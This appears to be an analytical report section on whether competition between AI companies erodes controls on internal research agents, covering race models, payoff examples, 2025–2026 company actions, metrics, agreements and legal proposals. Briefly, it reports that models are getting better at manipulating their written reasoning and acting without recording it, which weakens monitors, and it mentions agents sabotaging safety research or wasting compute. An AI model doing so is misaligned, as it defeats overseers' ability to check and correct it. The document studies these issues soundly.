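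Agents are already taking on longer work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Part of the rise may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. When researchers named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some of the ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said Codex had supplied key insights. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, sees another sign of change when a team asks for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips.

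The bound would also be more relevant to compute controls if agents worked autonomously. A rule about launching jobs affects only part of what agents contribute while they mainly assist people, but it could delay nearly all of their work if they come to run whole projects overnight.

### Metrics that would show the cost of controls

OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. It groups its own measurements into inputs, the research process and outputs. In October, METR proposed questions about the acceleration of AI research that it thinks the public needs answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI. Companies and METR have already used several of the relevant metrics, but most are of little use for estimating how much compute controls slow research.

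| Metric | Example of its use | How well it would show the cost of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time or spending | OpenAI | Poorly; agents can stay busy with other work while an important job waits |
| Share of code changes that agents complete alone | Google DeepMind | Poorly; it can be low because agents are weak or because a rule requires a person |
| Success rate by type of task | OpenAI | Partly; it identifies the steps where approval may be the only reason to involve a person |
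| Actions blocked and cases sent to people | Anthropic | Partly; it counts interruptions but not the time lost |
| Growth of a capability index | METR, at Anthropic | Only for large effects; scores lag behind research and also depend on compute |

Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can also look like faster progress on an index if an analyst carries the best score forward from one release to the next. It tested a version that avoids this problem by drawing a straight line between releases. Without such a correction, a safety rule that only delayed releases could appear to have slowed the research itself.

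None of the metrics in the table records how long jobs wait for a decision. A company could log that delay for each project, along with the staff time spent on reviews and the jobs that agents abandoned because of a control. If it introduced a control team by team, as OpenAI did with its new research environments, but chose the order at random, it would have a true experiment on how the control affects research velocity. It could also ask researchers, in the style of OpenAI's survey, how much of their team's compute they would give up to be free of an approval rule for three months. Their answers would still be guesses, but the company could compare them with the 30% that researchers would give up to keep the agents.

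## Whether competition wears the controls down

A company that keeps a control after its rivals have dropped theirs does research more slowly than they do, so it may relax the control even if every company would be safer if all of them kept it. Economists and philosophers have modelled this temptation as a race, and events in 2025 and 2026 give a first, incomplete test of the models.

### A model of a race

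*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

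A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, so skill matters more than taking risks when μ is large. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

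If there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI is more dangerous. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win anyway, so the extra danger weighs less in its decision. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

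| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1 (every precaution taken), so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity and μ are both low, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

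### A control that slows research by 5% or by 40%

An example with similar payoffs and invented numbers shows when a developer would keep a single control. Suppose two developers are evenly matched, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one of them keeps the control, its chance falls by one percentage point for every 1% of speed it loses. The control cuts the risk that the winner's AI causes a disaster, from 20% to 10%. Each developer values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.

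If both developers keep the control, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675. The table gives one developer's expected payoff in all four cases.

| Choice | Control slows research by 5% | Control slows research by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| The developer drops it, its rival keeps it | 0.643 | 0.765 |
| The developer keeps it, its rival drops it | 0.625 | 0.450 |
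| Both drop it | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by keeping the control if it slows research by 5%, and by dropping it if it slows research by 40%. At 40%, both developers therefore drop the control and end up with 0.600 each, although they would have had 0.675 each if both had kept it.

The two thresholds are slowdowns of 10% and about 14%. Whatever the other developer does, a developer keeps the control below 10% and drops it above 14%. In between, each keeps it as long as the other does. Developers would accept a larger slowdown for a more effective control. If it cut the risk from 20% to 2%, the thresholds would be about 15% and 29%.

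A lead also changes the result. If one developer starts with a 70% chance of winning, it keeps any control that slows it by less than 14%, whatever its rival does. For the developer that is behind, that threshold is 6%. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous move.

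By the estimates in earlier sections, automatic monitoring slows research by about 4% or less, which is below both thresholds. A quota that halves the compute for automated research slows it by about 42%, far above both.

### What later models change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a rule that set the same share of compute for all three and maximised their joint payoff. Each company races because it gets the whole benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating any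 one rival by about 2.5.

Gan's figures also imply how much a control must reduce danger to justify the delay it causes. A company that lost 5% of its speed would arrive about a month late, and would accept that only if the control removed about 6% of the danger from its own models. A company that lost 40% would arrive a year late, and the control would have to remove about 70% of that danger. If one rule bound all three companies, a year's delay would be worth accepting for a reduction in danger of about 2%.

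A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The share of compute that racing companies spend on capability research also rises with the number of companies, from 11% with two to 50% with three and 95% with four, the most the model allows. Gan took the 18 months and the level of danger from a worked scenario, and chose the strength of competition so that three companies would spend half their compute on research. The results are therefore more useful for understanding how the incentives work than for predicting the size of the effects.

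Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, and if the danger is high enough, racing cannot. Restraint can last without a contract because each firm knows that if it stopped holding back, the other would start racing again.

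The same threat could protect even the control that slows research heavily in the two-developer example. A developer that drops it alone expects 0.765, but only 0.600 once its rival has followed. Dropping the control is therefore a bad choice if the rival would notice quickly. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

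This is consistent with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because Armstrong and colleagues considered what teams know about each other's capabilities when each makes a single choice. If companies can also observe each other's controls and respond, a company has less to gain from secretly dropping one. At present, companies see each other's releases but learn little about the rules for each other's internal agents.

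### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Some companies have made their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, describes an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same.

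A conditional promise can discourage rivals from dropping a control, because they know how the company that made it will respond. It can also spread a lapse from one company to the next. Which effect is stronger depends on whether companies can see a lapse when it happens. OpenAI's condition concerns a release, which is public. With a similar condition about controls on internal agents, companies would have to rely on rumours and guesses, and a company under pressure could easily persuade itself that its rivals had already relaxed their controls.

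Companies also kept competing while they called for restraint. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, while METR was finding that the company's pace of progress had nearly doubled. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

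Other events that year are evidence against competition wearing the controls down. OpenAI tightened its controls in July and August without waiting for anyone else, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for weeks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as The Next Web reported. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence.

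OpenAI acted after a serious accident, when relaxing its controls would have been hard to defend. A better test will be whether the controls are still as strict a few years later, when a rival is ahead.

Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is a different kind of case because, by the company's account, no incident caused it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. In Gan's model, a six-week delay slightly reduces a company's chance of winning against two equally matched rivals, from 33% to 31%.

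Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. But it also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same filing, the company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news. Investors evidently didn't panic, but the rise doesn't show that they approved of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

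Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Gan's model would predict this when one company slows alone.

None of these is a known case of a company removing a control on its agents because a rival had removed one. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company would make such a change internally and probably leave no public record of it.

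### Selfish reasons to keep a control

Some controls also protect the company's lead. A rule that keeps agents away from model weights makes the weights harder for a competitor or a foreign government to steal. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of winning, and a theft would let its rival catch up, reducing that chance to 50%. A control that lowers the probability of theft from 30% to 5% raises the company's chance of winning by five percentage points on average. That offsets the loss from a 5% slowdown in the earlier example, even without counting the control's effect on safety.

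Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. A company would have good reason to do this to protect its trade secrets, even if it thought misaligned agents were harmless. But this protection mainly covers what competitors want, and an agent can sabotage safety research or waste compute without leaking any secrets.

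Lawsuits are a second reason. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Liability works best at preserving controls that a company is only slightly tempted to drop. In the two-developer example, suppose a control slows research by 15% and the rival keeps it. The other developer would keep it too if it faced damages worth 3% of the value of winning, payable if its AI causes a disaster. For the control that slows research by 40%, the damages would have to be about 70% of that value.

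Courts may also be unable to make a company pay for the worst disasters, because it might be bankrupt or the harm too widespread. Liability also depends on someone discovering the cause. A company that expects lawsuits may keep fewer records of how its agents behaved, which would make its own audits less useful.

Competition for staff can have the same effect. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but doubts it is enough. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate and that its race to build superintelligence encourages others to race too.

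### How a control weakens while the rule stays in place

A company can usually escape most of a control's effect without abolishing it, by granting exemptions that may each be reasonable. If teams win exemptions each quarter for a tenth of the jobs still covered, the rule covers 43% of the original jobs after two years. Exemptions for safety research are especially hard to police. Anthropic now keeps a new frontier model out of research on more capable models for 14 days after training, but allows its use for security and safety work. Tech Trenches notes that the company itself decides which work falls into each category.

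Staff can also move jobs to a lower-risk tier, or redefine what counts as one job while leaving the size limits unchanged. Either change speeds up research without reducing the number of tiers in the written policy.

Rushing reviewers weakens a control without changing the written policy. If a company doubles its number of agents from one year to the next without hiring more reviewers, each request gets half as much review time. The company can still report that a person approved every job in both years, but the second year's approvals provide much less assurance that the jobs were properly checked.

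Handing approval to an AI model may weaken a company's controls or strengthen them. Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did, so replacing tired reviewers with it could make a company safer. The change weakens controls if the company stops measuring what the model misses, or uses the time saved to remove people from the few decisions where careful review still helps.

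Controls can weaken even when nobody changes them. OpenAI monitors its agents partly by reading the reasoning they write down. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because written reasoning increasingly blends with messages the company has to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. A monitor that was adequate for last year's agents may miss what newer ones do, and a company in a race has little reason to check whether that has happened.

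### The controls most likely to erode

Competition is most likely to weaken a control that visibly slows research, does little for the company itself and is easy to loosen in private. The table applies these three criteria to the main controls, using the slowdowns from earlier sections.

| Control | Slowdown | What the company itself gains | Likely form of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every job | 57% for a chain of five-minute experiments with a 6.5-minute delay | Little, if reviewers tire | Exemptions and automatic approval |
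| Quota that halves research compute | 26% to 42% | Little | Repeated increases |
| Risk tiers | None for most jobs | Protection of weights and shared data | Jobs move to lower tiers |
| Automatic monitoring | About 4% or less | Fewer accidents | Fewer alerts, or slower responses to them |
| Restricted access to weights | Small, except for teams that need the newest model | Protection of trade secrets | Exceptions for particular teams |

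Competition is most likely to weaken job-by-job approval and tight quotas, and least likely to weaken restricted access. Every large company will probably keep monitoring, at least nominally, because it slows research so little. Companies are more likely to make it less sensitive, because each false alarm interrupts someone's work and a company can raise the alert threshold without telling anyone. Risk tiers fall in between, because most researchers never notice them, but the few teams they slow down have a strong reason to ask for exceptions.

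### Agreements between companies

If every company kept or dropped a control together, none would fall behind the others. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each frontier company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Their support may be limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

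American antitrust law is an obstacle to such an agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry it would strengthen the largest developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts a cartel that protects Anthropic from newcomers and open models.

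The worry is reasonable, because an agreement to slow research can raise profits whether or not it makes anyone safer. A shared minimum for controls, such as monitoring every agent that can reach the internet, should be easier to defend than a shared limit on research speed, because its purpose is clear and it leaves companies free to compete on research, models and prices. It would also protect the controls more directly.

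Six companies took a small step in this direction when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls are supposed to prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no legal requirements. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company could satisfy it by choosing a lenient auditor.

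Gan expects the race to be just as fast under the accord, because the accord doesn't limit speed. The accord could still reduce danger by improving safety work. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the companies respond by shifting more of their remaining compute into research.

### Outside evaluators and disclosure

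Evaluators with the same access as employees could tell whether a company follows its own rules. Amodei wants them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and OpenAI has said it will admit them too. They could notice changes that outsiders miss, such as shorter reviews and growing lists of exemptions. Reporting these changes to the public or to other companies would also make conditional promises more credible.

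Critics question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative points to links between METR's funders and Anthropic's leadership, and to Anthropic's payments to another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it. Companies also have secrets to protect, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report showed. Paying evaluators from a common fund and guaranteeing their access would reduce both problems, but would need legislation or a broad agreement.

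Required disclosure, which OpenAI favours for indicators of recursive self-improvement, would burden companies less. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, suggests a more limited version in which companies would share information about internal systems and their safeguards with selected staff and government agencies. This would keep commercially useful details from rivals, but rivals would also learn less about each other's restraint.

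The race models suggest that companies should disclose facts about their controls rather than their capabilities. Publishing capabilities might frighten a company that discovers it is behind, while publishing facts about controls would help everyone detect a lapse. Useful figures would include the share of jobs in each risk tier, the average time per review and the number of exemptions granted. A company can comply with a disclosure rule and still have weak controls, and Amodei wrote on his website in June that transparency laws and similar measures are not enough.

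The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody can monitor self-improvement from outside the way they can count missiles by satellite, because a datacentre training a new model looks just like one answering customers' questions. This is a serious problem for a treaty between hostile governments, but within a single country auditors could read the datacentre's job-scheduling records.

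### Legal minimums

A law that binds every company removes the advantage of dropping a control first. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, proposes several versions of such a law. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for that purpose would.

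If a company now spends half its compute on capability research, as Gan assumes, the proposal would cut that compute fivefold. Using the exponents from the models of research output, research would be 2 to 3.5 times slower. This makes the proposal far more drastic than any control on agents described so far, and its purpose is to slow research.

Companies would look for ways around the controls. They could pay another firm to generate training data and count the work as serving customers, or train their own models on customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban both. It also wants companies to publish their safety research, so that they gain nothing by labelling capability research as safety research. It admits that companies might then keep their best methods out of safety research, making it less useful.

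Limiting the share of compute a company can use also doesn't ensure that the company uses that compute carefully. A company restricted to 5% would want more from each GPU-hour, and could get it by dropping approval steps. A legal minimum for research controls would have to specify the controls, for example by requiring monitoring, isolated machines for risky jobs and a limit on each reviewer's workload.

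Another version would make companies wait some months after a model's training ended before using it for AI research. AI Futures Project suggests nine months. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with exceptions for safety work. If a company trained a better model every 90 days, researchers would be using the older model about 16% of the time under Anthropic's 14-day wait, and would always be one model behind under a 90-day wait. The rule would give people time to study a model before it helps build the next. But inspectors would have to decide which activities count as AI research, and the exceptions would be open to the same disputes as Anthropic's exceptions.

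A fourth proposal is a cap on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk. Companies could then choose the controls that reduce danger most for the speed they lose. AI Futures Project considers this the best system if governments run it well, but warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked. Risk is much harder to check than compute shares, though compute shares are a cruder measure.

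In his November essay, Amodei prefers blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would apply the law only to frontier companies, let states impose stricter rules and leave civil liability in place. Startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, replied that the plan gives officials great power without explaining who would control them, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Exempting small companies answers only part of this objection, because a small company that succeeds would eventually face the same rules.

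National laws also don't bind foreign competitors. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China learns much from their models. A law that slowed American research by 5% would reduce that lead only slightly, while one that more than halved its speed could eliminate it. The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so a slower pace combined with better security might lengthen the lead.
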